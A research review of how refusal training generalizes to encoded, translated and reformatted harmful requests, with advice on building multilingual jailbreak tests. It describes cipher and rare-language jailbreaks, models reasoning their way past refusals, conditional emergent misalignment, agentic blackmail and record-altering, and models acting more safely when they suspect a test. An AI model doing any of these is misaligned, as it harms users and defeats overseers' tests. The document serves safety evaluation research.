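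The researchers' other evidence is that refusal-trained models often produce a safe reply if they get enough attempts. When they drew 64 replies to each request and counted a failure only if all 64 were unsafe, the 8B model's failure rate on the CipherChat prompt fell from 58% to 16.5%. They conclude that the model has the relevant safety knowledge but doesn't use it reliably. That may be true, but the test is very lenient. A model with an independent 5% chance of giving a safe reply on each attempt would have a 96% chance of giving at least one in 64 attempts.

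Reasoning accounted for only part of the benefit. In a smaller experiment, Wang and colleagues added parts of the method one at a time. Training the 8B model to reason cut its rate on the CipherChat prompt from 50% to 2.5%, but its rate on the online jailbreak prompts only fell from 31.5% to 30%. Also training it to rate the safety of its own reasoning lowered the jailbreak rate to 11%, and training it to base its final answer on those ratings lowered it to 4.5%.

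The printed examples show why the last part mattered. Asked for help planning a violent protest, the model trained only to reason wrote that the request was harmful, then gave instructions. The model trained to rate its reasoning gave part of it the lowest possible safety score but still answered. Training a model to recognise harm in its chain of thought is therefore not enough unless the training also ties the answer to that recognition.

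The quality of the reasoning mattered too. When a 32B model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 wrote the training examples instead of GPT-4o, the resulting 8B model gave unsafe answers to 18% of plain harmful requests, compared with 3.5% when it was trained on short refusals. More detailed guidelines reduced the 18% to 2%.

Methods that don't use written reasoning can also reduce unsafe responses to disguised requests. With two methods that shape a model's activations directly, Llama 3 8B responded unsafely to 2% of requests in the past tense and 2% to 4% of those using persuasion. Reasoning training left the same model with rates of 6% and 26%. It preserved helpfulness fairly well, though, with a score of 92% on XSTest, compared with 95% for the original model and 80% for one of the two activation methods.

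### When reasoning leads away from refusal

Many developers teach open models to reason by training them only on mathematics, science or code. Yong and Bach (2026), in *Self-Jailbreaking*, tested how this affects safety in nine such models with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters. Before this training, the models gave harmful answers to fewer than 5% of a standard set of 313 harmful requests. Afterwards, they gave harmful answers to between 60% and 95%. The threshold for a harmful answer was low, at 2 on a scale from 1 to 5, but it was the same before and after training.

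The requests were in plain English, with no attempt to deceive the model. In 20% to 60% of the successful cases, the model's chain of thought contained what Yong and Bach call self-jailbreaking, in which the model reasons its way past its own safety training. For example, a model asked how to steal customers' credit card details reasoned that the user might be a security professional testing defences. Nothing in the request supported this, but the model then described how to carry out the theft.

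In more than 85% of these cases, the chain of thought correctly described the request as harmful or illegal, so failure to recognise harm doesn't explain them. When Yong and Bach asked three of the models directly whether requests were safe, the models classified 95% to 99% correctly. The problem was also hard to predict from the training data. One model had trained on only 1,000 science and puzzle examples, and the researchers found none of the common self-jailbreaking phrases in them.

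Yong and Bach tested whether the self-justifying sentences contribute to the failure by pausing one model's reasoning at each such sentence and having the model rewrite it until it no longer made an excuse. The original sentences lowered an internal measure of how harmful the model judged the request to be and raised a measure of its tendency to comply. The rewritten sentences changed neither measure noticeably. Pushing the model's activations back toward recognising harm restored refusals, even after the model had made an excuse.

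Adding just 50 examples of safety reasoning to the original 1,000 training examples produced a model that refused over 95% of harmful requests and reasoned as well as before. About 37% of its safe replies still contained self-jailbreaking in the chain of thought, so the training mostly taught the model to refuse despite its own arguments for complying. Yong and Bach worked mainly in English, so it is not known whether 50 English examples would restore refusals in Yoruba or in a cipher.

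In *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains*, Pathmanathan and Huang (2026) found that even models trained to reason about safety keep some of their earlier habits. They trained six small models (0.5 to 14 billion parameters) on safety reasoning written by larger ones. A larger or safer teacher model did not always produce a safer student. The researchers also sampled eight replies to each harmful request. Many requests that had received an unsafe reply got safe ones more than half the time, so a single reply is an unreliable guide to what the model has learned.

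The model's activations at the end of unsafe replies were more similar to those of the same model before safety reasoning training than its activations at the end of safe replies were. Choosing whichever of the eight replies was least similar to the old model cut unsafe responses by an average of 28% to 35% on three benchmarks, while choosing at random made almost no difference. The method still worked after reinforcement learning. These results suggest that the training adds a new way of responding without removing the old one, although similarity alone cannot show that the old behavior caused the unsafe replies. None of the three benchmarks tests encoded text, where the model might be more likely to return to its old behavior.

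Training a model on a reasoning model's refusals without the reasoning behind them can make it easier to jailbreak. In *Response-Based Knowledge Distillation for Multilingual Jailbreak Prevention Unwittingly Compromises Safety*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues trained three open models on refusals from OpenAI's o1-mini, and the success rate of multilingual jailbreaks rose by as much as 16.6 percentage points.

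### Does reasoning turn the request back into plain text?

These studies suggest but do not test the hypothesis that reasoning helps with unfamiliar forms by turning the request back into plain text. A model processes each token of its chain of thought through all its layers, so once o1 has written out a decoded ROT13 message, it can process the request as ordinary English, which can trigger its trained refusals.

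Writing out the decoded request would get around the problem of late recognition, in which the harm in an enciphered request seems to register only in layers after the one where a refusal normally starts. Once the model has written the decoded words, the earlier layers can process them too. The hypothesis could also explain why mathematical encoding still works on reasoning models, because a model can solve a problem in symbols without restating in English what the solution is for. But putting a request into mathematical form may also change its apparent purpose, which would explain the same result without the hypothesis.

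Seeing a request in plain text cannot be enough to make a model refuse it, since the models Yong and Bach studied reasoned their way out of refusing requests that were in English from the start. The hypothesis therefore applies best to models whose safety training covers their reasoning.

A small experiment in BlueDot's *Multilingual Safety Alignment Is Not "Just Translate the Prompt"* counts somewhat against extending the idea to natural languages. It trained models on translated safety prompts, with the reasoning either left in English or translated too. Translating the reasoning worked better, but leaving it in English should have worked better if English reasoning were the key to refusing. A model may not need English to refuse a request in a language it knows well, whereas it has to decode a cipher before it can do anything else.

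The most direct test would send the same encoded requests to one model with its reasoning on and off. It would also need the plain-English versions in both modes, because switching reasoning off can change safety in ordinary text. Yong and Bach cite work by Jiang and colleagues (2025), who found that preventing reasoning models from thinking made them substantially safer. If *H* is the unsafe-response rate, the benefit of reasoning that is specific to the encoding is:

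benefit = [*H*(encoded, off) − *H*(plain, off)] − [*H*(encoded, on) − *H*(plain, on)]

Suppose that a model with reasoning off gives harmful answers to 2% of plain requests and 40% of encoded ones, and that with reasoning on the rates are 1% and 10%. Encoding then adds 38 points without reasoning and 9 points with it, so reasoning narrows the gap by 29 points. A difference near zero would mean that reasoning does not specifically help restore refusals of encoded requests.

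A positive result could still come from the model's deliberation about the rules rather than from seeing the request in plain text. To separate the two, the tester could keep reasoning off and place the decoded request next to the encoded one. If refusals returned to their usual rate, the plain text would be enough to explain the result. Otherwise, deliberation would have to explain the rest of the effect.

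Switching reasoning off may also leave the model unable to read the cipher, which would lower its rate of harmful answers and hide the benefit of reasoning. The test therefore needs formats that the model can read without reasoning, and it should check comprehension with reasoning on and off. Bold Unicode letters would suit a model like Tülu 3 8B, which read them perfectly but still refused less than half of the harmful requests. Someone would first have to train a version of the model that could reason.

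## What do these tests say about alignment beyond refusal?

Testing whether a model refuses the same request in different forms reveals little about whether it is honest, what it values or how it behaves when it acts on its own. Some 2026 studies test these more directly. In one, four commercial models fetched a web page for 39% of harmful requests in English and 73% in Igbo. In another, versions of GPT-4o trained partly on insecure code gave normal answers to everyday questions, but misbehaved in 22% of the answers they had to write as Python text. A model can behave well in every language and format tested and still behave badly in a new situation.

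### Refusal and honesty

Refusing a harmful request is good behavior, but it provides no evidence about honesty. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark that measures eight kinds of bad behavior separately. For four of them, including dangerous and abusive content, the benchmark counts a refusal as a good result. It leaves refusals out for the other four because they contain no answer to check: deception, hallucination, discrimination and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). The researchers tested eight open models fine-tuned on data that causes misbehavior and found that models with similar overall scores could misbehave in quite different ways.

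One experiment in *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) shows that a model can do well on one measure of alignment and poorly on another. Llama 3.3 70B began with no misaligned answers on a general test but scored only 56.3% on MASK, an honesty benchmark. Fine-tuning it on risky financial advice raised the share of misaligned answers to 40.7%, while its honesty score fell only to 46.2%. Steering its activations toward honesty then raised that score to 79.4%, but 24.2% of its answers on the general test were still misaligned.

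An honesty test in a cipher or a rare language would also have to separate lies from mistakes, because a model that reads Yoruba badly will say more false things in Yoruba without being any less honest.

### The quality of answers to harmless requests

Safety training can also affect people who ask for nothing harmful. Yoon, Park and Ritter (2026), in *Who Pays More for Safety?*, compared four open models with copies that lacked the refusal direction. They asked both versions harmless questions that sound dangerous, such as how to kill a Python process, in English and five other languages. GPT-5-mini then judged which answer was more helpful. They define the safety cost in a language *L* as:

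cost(*L*) = P(the unaligned version gives the more helpful answer | *L*)

A score of 50% means the two versions are equally helpful. The first row of the table averages Llama 3.3 70B, Qwen2.5 72B and Gemma 3 27B. For the last row, the researchers trained two versions of Qwen3 8B, one with safety data and one without, so they did not need to remove anything.

| Comparison | English | Chinese | Thai |
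|---|---|---|---|
| Three models, refusal direction removed | 31.6% | 35.8% | 41.2% |
| Qwen3 32B, refusal direction removed | 57.4% | 55.6% | 45.0% |
| Qwen3 8B, trained with and without safety data | 57.9% | 41.5% | 39.5% |

Yoon and colleagues conclude that safety training consistently reduces performance more in other languages than in English. The first row supports this, but both Qwen3 comparisons show the opposite. The researchers attribute Qwen3's small loss in other languages to safety training that barely takes effect outside English. This explanation fits the last row, where all the safety data was in English.

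"Cost" is also a misleading name for the figures in the first row. They are all below 50%, which means the judge preferred the safety-trained models in every language shown, though by a smaller margin outside English. Removing the refusal direction may have made the copies less helpful in other ways.

The study's most useful result is that counting refusals can miss differences in the quality of answers. On the set of questions closest to the boundary between safe and unsafe, differences in refusals explained most of the safety-trained models' disadvantage. On the other two sets, these models refused hardly more often than their copies, and where both versions answered, the judge's preferences depended mainly on how practical and complete the answers were. A model could therefore refuse equally often in Korean and English but give worse answers in Korean.

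### Using a tool and writing the answer

A model acting as an agent makes decisions before it writes an answer. In their web-page test, Nawal and colleagues measured these two stages separately. They gave ten models 296 harmful requests, each with a web page that would help with the task. In a system prompt, they instructed the models to consider whether a request was appropriate and safe before fetching anything. On average, the models fetched the page for 46.9% of requests in English and 67.4% of requests in six other languages.

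The table shows how the four commercial models changed from English to Igbo. The last column is the product of the other two.

| Model | Fetched the page | Harmful answer after fetching | Harmful answer overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 21.3% → 77.4% | 44.4% → 79.9% | 9.5% → 61.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 39.5% → 48.0% | 73.5% → 76.8% | 29.0% → 36.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 49.2% → 79.3% | 21.4% → 76.5% | 10.5% → 60.7% |
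| GPT-4.1 | 46.3% → 88.5% | 46.7% → 69.8% | 21.6% → 61.8% |

Unlike Llama 3.2 3B in Swahili, the commercial models did worse at both stages in Igbo. They fetched the page for about 95% of harmless requests in both languages, but the gap between harmless and harmful requests shrank from 56.5 to 22.0 percentage points in Igbo. The models were therefore less selective, not just more willing to use the tool. Fetching a page does no damage by itself, so the results may not carry over to tools that can delete files or send money.

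In another test, Nawal and colleagues kept the request in English and the page in translation, and changed only the language of the answer. The commercial models gave harmful answers 12.3 percentage points more often when they had to reply in Chinese or Hindi instead of English. For Igbo and Swahili the rise was 1.4 points, which could be chance. These models read English well, so they are unlikely to have misunderstood the request. As in the Base64 tests of 2023, the form of the reply affected whether the model refused.

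### Groups of agents in 16 languages

Fukui (2026), in *Alignment as Iatrogenesis*, makes the boldest claim about language and conduct, that a safety measure can make a group of agents behave worse. In each simulation, Llama 3.3 70B played ten residents of an institution for 15 turns. Scripted events put them under growing pressure to accept sexual coercion and to exclude anyone who resisted. Fukui instructed some, all or none of the agents to refuse to take part in abuse and to protect vulnerable people. This instruction was the safety measure, so the study tests a safety prompt rather than safety training.

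Fukui scored each conversation with a "collective pathology index":

index = *z*(private thoughts) + *z*(sexual content) − *z*(protective speech)

Each term is the share of utterances that contain certain keywords or punctuation, and *z* expresses that share in standard deviations from an average. In English, the index fell from 1.27 when no agents had the instruction to −1.22 when all ten did, but in Japanese it rose from −0.52 to 1.00. It fell in eight of 16 languages, including Russian, Turkish and Spanish, and rose in the other eight, including Dutch and French.

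These results are weak evidence that the instruction did harm. The two groups of languages differed significantly only in private thoughts, which the program detected from brackets and asterisks, and not in sexual content or protective speech. The split may therefore reflect how Llama marks a character's thoughts in each language rather than how the agents treated one another. When Fukui added groups in which only some agents had the instruction, the fall in the first eight languages was clear, but the rise in the other eight was not statistically significant overall. The method description also contains an error, because standardising the scores as described for the first experiment would make the average in every condition zero.

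The instruction was in English even when the agents spoke another language. Fukui acknowledges that the Japanese result might come from the difficulty of applying an English instruction to a Japanese conversation, which would be a simpler explanation than one based on Japanese culture.

Fukui repeated the English and Japanese tests with GPT-4o-mini and Qwen3-Next-80B. The instruction counted as working if it increased protective speech by a factor of more than 1.2. Llama passed this check, with factors of 1.63 in Japanese and 2.41 in English, but the other two models failed it in both languages, with factors from 0.74 to 1.17. The index still fell in English for both, though significantly only for GPT-4o-mini, and it did not rise in Japanese for either. Only Llama has shown the Japanese effect, but the other two models are a poor test of it because the instruction may not have worked on them.

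### Bad behavior that depends on the format

Researchers have better evidence that format can affect whether a model shows bad behavior it has learned. In 2025, Betley and colleagues found that fine-tuning GPT-4o to write insecure code also made it misbehave on unrelated questions, for example by giving dangerous advice or praising Nazis. They called this emergent misalignment. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) recounts that the share of misaligned answers rose from 20% to 65% when the questions contained cues from coding tasks.

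Dubiński and colleagues then mixed the insecure code with ordinary helpful conversations, a remedy proposed in earlier work. They asked the model eight everyday questions, such as how to make money quickly, with and without a system prompt telling it to write its answer as a Python string. The table gives the share of misaligned answers.

| Model | Insecure code in the training mix | No format instruction | Answer as a Python string |
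|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 20% | Below 0.4% | 22.3% |
| GPT-4o | 90% | Below 0.4% | 25.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 20% | Below 2.1% | 31.2% |
| GPT-4.1 | 90% | Below 2.1% | 43.3% |

This test changed the form of the questions but kept their meaning, and without it the remedy would have seemed to work. The models failed because they had learned bad behavior in a familiar form, not because of mismatched generalization. A tester who tried only ciphers and rare languages could easily have missed that behavior.

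A topic can have the same effect as a format. After training on recipes, 20% of which were for poisonous fish dishes, GPT-4o gave a misaligned reply 8.7% of the time to a remark about boredom on a fishing trip, but never when the remark was about a road trip. Dubiński and colleagues point out that testers who don't know what was in the training data are unlikely to guess such cues.

Emergent misalignment can be largely reversed, and many models don't consistently develop it. After GPT-4o had been trained only on insecure code, further training on 10,000 helpful conversations reduced its misalignment rate in the Python format to 0.41%. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) found that only two of 12 open models, DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3-235B, consistently became misaligned after training on insecure code.

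### A new form and a new situation

Changing the form of a request doesn't change the right response, but putting the model in a new situation may, since it may have different tools, deal with different people and face higher stakes. Results from new situations are therefore harder to interpret, but they cover behavior that no rewording of a chat request would bring out.

A model that behaves well in chat may still misbehave in other situations. Dubiński and colleagues describe a 2025 experiment by MacDiarmid and colleagues on models that had learned to cheat at their training tasks. Safety training on chat removed the resulting misbehavior from chat tests, but up to 70% of it remained on some tests where the model acted as an agent.

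Kutasov and colleagues studied the same problem at Anthropic, using tests in which a model acting as an agent could blackmail someone or cause other harm. Training on dilemmas similar to the tests reduced misbehavior on those tests but not on separate automated audits. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a near-zero blackmail rate after such training, but it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5 and later models in situations far from its training.

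Training that looked less like the tests generalized better. In one version, Claude practised advising users who faced ethical dilemmas. In another, it trained on documents about Anthropic's principles for Claude and on stories about well-behaved AIs. This second version cut misbehavior on the agent tests by more than a factor of three.

Training on a single language game likewise lowered unsafe responses in that game far more than in others. In both cases, training on examples close to the test makes the test score a worse guide to the model's behavior elsewhere. After developers had made progress on the blackmail tests, Anthropic published a broader search of simulated workplaces. It found agents altering records, hiding a code change and mislabelling a transcript, which translating the blackmail tests into other languages would not have revealed.

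Passing a test that changes only the form of a request also leaves a model's values uncertain. Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained models on documents about their developer's rules before the usual alignment training. Two models with identical alignment training could then adopt different values, depending on the documents. They might still refuse the same harmful requests in every language and cipher, because both sets of values lead to refusal. Distinguishing them would require a situation in which their values lead to different behavior.

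### Does a failure show bad values?

If a model refuses a harmful request in English but answers it in Igbo, the failure could hurt people. It is still weak evidence that the model has harmful aims. Incomplete safety training would produce the same pattern, and some models detect that a request is harmful without refusing it. A model hiding harmful aims would also have no obvious reason to reveal them mainly in the languages that safety training covered least.

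If having a value means acting on it in every form of input a model understands, it is reasonable to conclude that a model which stops avoiding harm when the wording changes never had a dependable commitment to avoiding it. That would not mean the model has harmful values.

Harmless requests help distinguish a failure to refuse from a broader alignment problem. In the Igbo tests, the models gave harmful help to users who asked for it, while in the Python tests they gave harmful answers to innocent questions. Suppose a model answers a question, written in an unfamiliar form, about cutting down a stop sign. If it also gives a road crew sound advice in that form about putting one up, it is probably just being helpful in a form its refusals don't cover. If it gives the crew dangerous advice that it would not give in plain English, and a comprehension check shows that it understood the question,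 the problem goes beyond refusal.

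## How is a systematic test built?

A systematic test sends matched harmful and harmless requests to a model in several forms and keeps everything else the same. At least one form should be new, because a developer may have trained the model on any form already public. Much of the remaining work is checking translations and scores. Vij, Chua and colleagues (2026) report in *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* that an AI judge disagreed with human reviewers on 18.9% of replies in Japanese, but on no more than 5% in English. The model may also detect from a strange format that it is being tested, and this problem is harder to deal with.

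### Step 1: choose the system

A team first decides whether to test the model alone or the product people use, which may also have filters. Testing the model alone shows what its safety training achieved, while testing the product shows what a user could get from the whole system. The Frontier Model Forum recommends testing each separately, because a failure outside English could come from the model or from a filter, and each needs a different fix.

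FAR.AI, a nonprofit research organisation, tests commercial models with whatever defences each company has added. In *AI Security Leaderboard*, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) tested such models in July 2026 with requests about weapons and cyberattacks. They called an attack universal if it worked on at least 75% of the requests in one field, such as chemistry. Among 1,000 randomly assembled attacks, they found 63 universal ones for Grok 4.5, 18 for Gemini 3.1 Pro and none for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol.

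These results are useful for comparing the risk of misuse, but they don't show whether Fable 5 itself refused or a filter blocked the answer. FAR.AI's announcement, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), also cautions that a model with no universal jailbreak "is not certified secure", since FAR.AI tried only a representative set of attacks. A team studying safety training would do better to run an open model on its own computers or get access to a commercial model without its filters.

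### Step 2: write matched requests

Each harmful request should be clear enough to keep its meaning in every cipher, language and format tested. It should be paired with a harmless request that has the same topic, length and style, so that the main difference is whether the answer would do harm.

The harmless set also has to be large enough to detect changes in refusals. Zhou and colleagues used 50 harmless requests in their study of partly translated prompts. The estimated effects on refusals of these requests ranged from a fall of 8 percentage points to a rise of 6, and none was distinguishable from zero, so they couldn't tell whether the effects they had found were specific to harmful content.

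Direct requests and elaborate jailbreaks belong in separate test sets. *Scaling Multilingual Safety and Reasoning Evaluation through Reasoning-Guided Translation* found that translating long jailbreak prompts into Bengali raised Qwen2.5 7B's refusal rate by 41.1 points. Even when the models did not refuse, their replies were less harmful outside English, probably because the models followed the prompts' role-play less well. Mixing those prompts with direct requests could hide a drop in how often a model refuses the direct ones.

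Writing new requests is safer than reusing a public benchmark. The Frontier Model Forum points out that most multilingual benchmarks are translations of older English ones. If the English version has leaked into a model's training data, the translations are not fully new to the model either.

### Step 3: keep the rest of the prompt the same

The plain-text baseline needs the same instructions and examples as the encoded prompts, including any explanation of an invented code. This surrounding text can affect refusals by itself, as it did in CipherChat.

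The settings should also stay the same. Timm and colleagues recorded how much reasoning each model did, since more reasoning generally makes a model harder to jailbreak. In the translation study, a reply limit of 768 tokens cut off more replies in other languages than in English, because other scripts need more tokens for the same content. Truncated replies contain less harmful detail, so the models looked safer in those languages. A team can avoid this by setting a high limit and counting the replies that still reach it.

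### Step 4: choose forms from familiar to new

The forms should range from ones that developers have probably included in safety training to ones they cannot have included. A series might begin with Base64, continue with a published but little-known cipher, and end with a code that a program generates for the test. If the model refuses harmful requests in Base64 but not in the new code, it has probably learned to refuse only in particular forms.

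New codes are usually both less familiar to the model and harder for it to read, and either could cause a drop in refusals. The team therefore needs codes that the model can read about equally well, and can check this beforehand with harmless text. The team should also generate several codes and vary their details, because in Long and colleagues' experiments, training on one language game often failed to carry over to the same game with different filler characters. The developer of a commercial model may have a record of any code already sent to it, so later tests need new codes.

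If the team trains a model itself, it should keep whole families of forms out of the training data, such as all the languages in a closely related group or every cipher that replaces one letter with another. *How I Aligned Your Model* held back 16 languages, including Bosnian, but not Croatian, which is very similar. After training, Llama's refusal rate on harmless requests fell from 17.8% to zero in Bosnian and from 22.0% to 4.9% in Basque, which was also held back and has no known living relatives. Another model, Apertus, reached zero in both, so the difference isn't consistent. Still, good behavior in Bosnian is weak evidence of generalization when the training data included Croatian.

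Teams that only test finished models can use the same principle. They can adjust their instructions and their judge on some families of forms and save the others for the final test.

### Step 5: translate in more than one way

A team can produce requests in Yoruba by machine-translating English ones, or by having native speakers translate them or write new ones. Machine translation is the cheapest, while requests written from scratch by native speakers are the most natural but don't match the English ones.

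Using all three on some of the requests helps separate these effects. A difference in results between machine and native translation suggests that translation quality matters, while one between native translation and native authorship suggests an effect of wording or cultural framing. For the second comparison, the team should also translate the native-written requests into English to provide a baseline with the same framing. Faruna's benchmark of Nigerian languages lacked this baseline.

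Translations need human review as well as automatic scoring. *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (2026) used Claude Opus to translate 199 harmful requests into five Indian languages and scored every translation with a program. The score measures accuracy and fluency but not whether a request is still harmful, so native speakers checked a small sample for that. For *AfriGuard*, reviewers checked the translated requests for accuracy, naturalness and meaning, and read the translated replies to make sure that refusals were still refusals.

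### Step 6: check the judge in every form

Scoring is easiest if the model replies in plain English, because the judge then reads the same kind of text in every condition. If the model replies in a code, a program should decode the reply by rule, because a language model might correct mistakes while decoding and hide signs that the tested model was confused. Yoruba can't be decoded by rule, so Yoruba speakers have to read a sample of the original replies.

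The judge also needs a category for replies that neither help nor refuse. Nawal and colleagues tested small models in Igbo and Swahili and found that only 17.9% of the non-harmful replies were refusals, while 79.2% were deflections or failed attempts to answer.

Timm and colleagues used GPT-5.4-mini as the judge. It scored each reply for compliance, relevance and the share of expected harmful details it contained, and a reply counted as a success only if it passed on all three. The judge agreed with human labels on 89.0% of 600 replies. It wrongly counted as successes 2.3% of the replies that people labelled unsuccessful, and it missed 23.6% of the successful ones, with a miss rate of about a third in biology. The leaderboard's counts are therefore probably too low.

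Such errors distort a comparison between forms if the judge misses a larger share of harmful answers in one form than in another. Suppose a model gives harmful answers to 20% of requests in both English and Yoruba, and the judge misses 10% of those answers in English and 40% in Yoruba. The measured rates would be 18% and 12%, and the model would look safer in Yoruba.

Researchers often skip this check in multilingual and low-resource settings, where it matters most. *Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) reviewed 33 papers that used AI judges in these settings. In 23 of them, the researchers compared the judge with people or trusted labels in at least one language, but sometimes only in English. Fifteen relied on a single family of judge models. A second judge from another developer would reveal some errors, but both judges may be weak in the same language, so human labels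 are still necessary.

### Does an odd format tell the model that it is being tested?

Few people write questions about stop signs in Base64, so a model may identify such a question as a likely test. If it then behaves more carefully than it would with a real user, the test overstates its safety.

Models can often recognise tests even in ordinary text. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) collected 746 records of chats and longer tasks, some from tests and some from real use, and asked 12 models which were which. The models' AUC scores ranged from 0.76 to 0.89, where 0.5 is guessing. In the Anthropic, OpenAI and Google families, the newest model scored highest. These scores measure how well models recognise tests when asked, but a model answering a request may never consider whether it is being tested.

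Evidence is mixed on whether models behave differently when they suspect they are being tested. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) describes one study that found little effect in open reasoning models and another in which suspicion made the open model Kimi K2.5 refuse more often. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) tested 37 open models and found that their ability to detect a test was only weakly related to most measures of their behavior.

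Signs of testing can also affect harmful and harmless requests differently. *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* tested four kinds of cue suggesting monitoring or evaluation. Each raised the odds of refusal more for harmful requests than for harmless ones, and the most explicit cue had the largest effect. Harmless twins therefore can't fully reveal or cancel the effect of a model's suspicion that it is being tested.

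The model's belief about a test's purpose may matter more than whether it suspects a test. In *Not All Eval-Awareness Is Equal*, Zhuang and Aranguri (2026) sampled 500 replies from Qwen3-32B to each of 55 harmful requests and sorted the replies by what the model had written in its reasoning.

| What the model suspected | Refusal rate |
|---|---|
| No mention of a test | 34.7% |
| A test of its abilities | 42.6% |
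| A test of its safety | 79.8% |

This could be a serious problem for tests with ciphers, because a cipher looks like a puzzle. Suppose a model interprets harmful requests in plain English as a safety test and encoded ones as a test of its decoding skills. Going by these rates, its refusal rate would fall from about 80% to 43%, which would look like mismatched generalization even if the model recognised the harm equally well in both.

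The evidence for this explanation is limited. Zhuang and Aranguri did not test ciphers, and they chose requests that made this one model especially suspicious. They also inserted suspicions into the model's reasoning and concluded that this affected its behavior, but the paper is inconsistent about the direction of the effect. The correlation in the table is clearer, but it could arise because some requests both look more like safety tests and are easier to refuse.

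A team can at least measure how often the model suspects a test. It can count how often the model's reasoning mentions one in each form of the request, and record whether the model suspects a test of ability or of safety. It can also show the model the transcripts afterwards and ask which came from tests. Li and colleagues recommend reporting such scores alongside safety results. If the model is much more likely to take encoded requests for tests than plain ones, the team should be less confident that the encoding itself caused the difference in refusals.

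### What government institutes learned from testing ten languages

The joint exercise that Vij and colleagues describe is the best-documented attempt by governments to build a shared multilingual test. Singapore's AI Safety Institute led it in 2025, with counterparts from eight other governments, including the European Union. The exercise tested two open models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2 27B, on privacy, violent crime, non-violent crime, intellectual property and jailbreaks. Singapore ran the tests, and each institute reviewed the replies in one to three languages.

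On average, reviewers found 85.1% of one model's replies acceptable and 73.7% of the other's. Safeguards were usually slightly weaker outside English, by no more than about 10 to 15 points. The models are now old, so the lessons about method are more useful than these rates.

The translation rules required translators to leave people's names unchanged, but English names turn a Korean or Telugu prompt into a mixed-language one, which is a different test. Whether a request was harmful sometimes depended on local law. The Canadian reviewers, who handled Cantonese, found that a request about T. S. Eliot's *The Waste Land*, meant to involve copyright infringement, was harmless in Canada because the poem's copyright had expired there.

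The judge was not consistently less accurate in languages with less available text. It disagreed with reviewers most often in Japanese, followed by Telugu at 15.0%, but no more than 5% of the time in Swahili. A team therefore can't check the judge only in the rarest languages and assume that it works in the others. The judge's most common error was accepting a reply that began with a warning and then gave harmful help. Reviewers also noticed that models avoided blunt refusals in French, Korean, Japanese and Farsi, so a program that looks for direct refusals would miss some refusals in those languages.

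The institutes added a "not applicable" label during the exercise because some replies made no sense. For most languages they had only one run and few reviewers, so they recommend repeated runs and more cross-checking. They also published the test data, which lets other researchers repeat the work but also lets developers train on the same prompts.

### Publish the results and withhold working prompts

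A report should give the overall results for each form, language and type of harm, along with the method and the judge's error rates. It should leave out prompts that get past safety training, since anyone could use them. Timm and colleagues published a redacted report after sharing the full version with the companies, which could then correct mistakes and improve their defences. Governments, AI safety institutes, developers and established security researchers can ask for the full version.

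The dangerous requests have to be kept secret even before the test is published. The Frontier Model Forum warns that they can leak through translators, online translation services and the platforms where people label replies. But withholding the requests makes it harder for outsiders to find errors in them. Publishing some harmless counterparts and letting trusted researchers inspect the full set would partly make up for this.

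The report should also name every language tested, including English. In their 2025 review of safety research, Yong and colleagues found no mention of the language studied in 50.6% of English-only papers. They recommend reporting the worst result as well as the average. In one study they cite, the open model Vicuna averaged 69.3 out of 100 for harmlessness across ten languages but scored 18.4 in Bengali.

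### An example with 15,000 replies

Suppose a team writes 200 harmful requests and 100 harmless ones, each harmless request matched to a harmful one. It puts all 300 into five forms: plain English, Base64, a little-known published cipher, Yoruba and a newly generated code. It collects ten replies to each version.

300 requests × 5 forms × 10 replies = 15,000 replies

Each form has 2,000 replies to harmful requests and 1,000 to harmless ones. Every prompt begins with the same instructions, which explain the codes and ask for an answer in English. The table shows what the team can learn from each comparison.

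| Comparison | Question it answers |
|---|---|
| Harmful requests in plain English and in another form | Does changing the form lead to more harmful answers? |
| Harmless requests in plain English and in another form | Does the form make the model refuse or misunderstand ordinary requests? |
| The 100 matched pairs within one form | Does the model still distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones? |
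| Base64, the published cipher and the new code | Do refusals weaken as the code becomes less familiar? |
| Yoruba and the codes | Does safety training carry over better to a natural language than to a code? |
| The ten replies to one request | Does the model fail occasionally or every time? |

Suppose the model gives harmful answers to 2% of harmful requests in plain English, 3% in Base64, 25% in the published cipher and 30% in the new code. It also answers about 95% of the harmless requests properly in all four. The model can evidently read the codes, so poor comprehension is unlikely to explain the harmful answers. Its safety training probably covers Base64 but does not extend reliably to other codes.

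Ten replies to the same request all depend on its wording and topic, so 15,000 replies collected this way provide less evidence than one reply to each of 15,000 different requests. If the team can collect more replies, it will usually learn more by adding new requests than by repeating the same ones.

The team also needs human reviewers to check the judge. If they label 600 replies, they will have 120 for each form. If 2% of replies to harmful requests are harmful, a random 120 of those replies would include only two or three harmful ones, too few to estimate how many the judge misses. The reviewers should therefore read extra replies that the judge flagged, as well as a random sample of those it passed.

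Two changes would make the test more informative. The team could also send the 300 plain requests without the shared instructions, which would add 3,000 replies and show whether those instructions affect refusals. It could also use ten new codes instead of one, with a different code for each of the ten replies to a request. This would add no replies and would keep the result from depending on one unusually easy or difficult code. However, the team could no longer tell whether replies to the same request varied by chance or because of the code.

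## How should the results be measured and compared?

An unsafe-response rate depends on the model, what the judge counts as unsafe, how many attempts the tester makes and which settings they try. In one 2026 study, the success rate of an attack using rare languages was 96.0%, 62.7% or 2.7%, depending on the method of judging. In another, an invented code seemed to get harmful answers to 81% of requests in one setting, but that setting left every letter unchanged. Other measures can show whether a model still distinguishes harmful requests from harmless ones, how much results vary between similar codes, and whether a failure comes from the model, the language or a particular request. Testers still need a plain-text baseline for comparison, whichever of these measures they use.

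### Three judges and three rates

In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) translated 50 harmful requests into Scots Gaelic, Hmong, Zulu and Guarani. They sent the translations to three open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, which gave 150 request-model pairs. They counted a pair as a success if the attack worked in any of the four languages.

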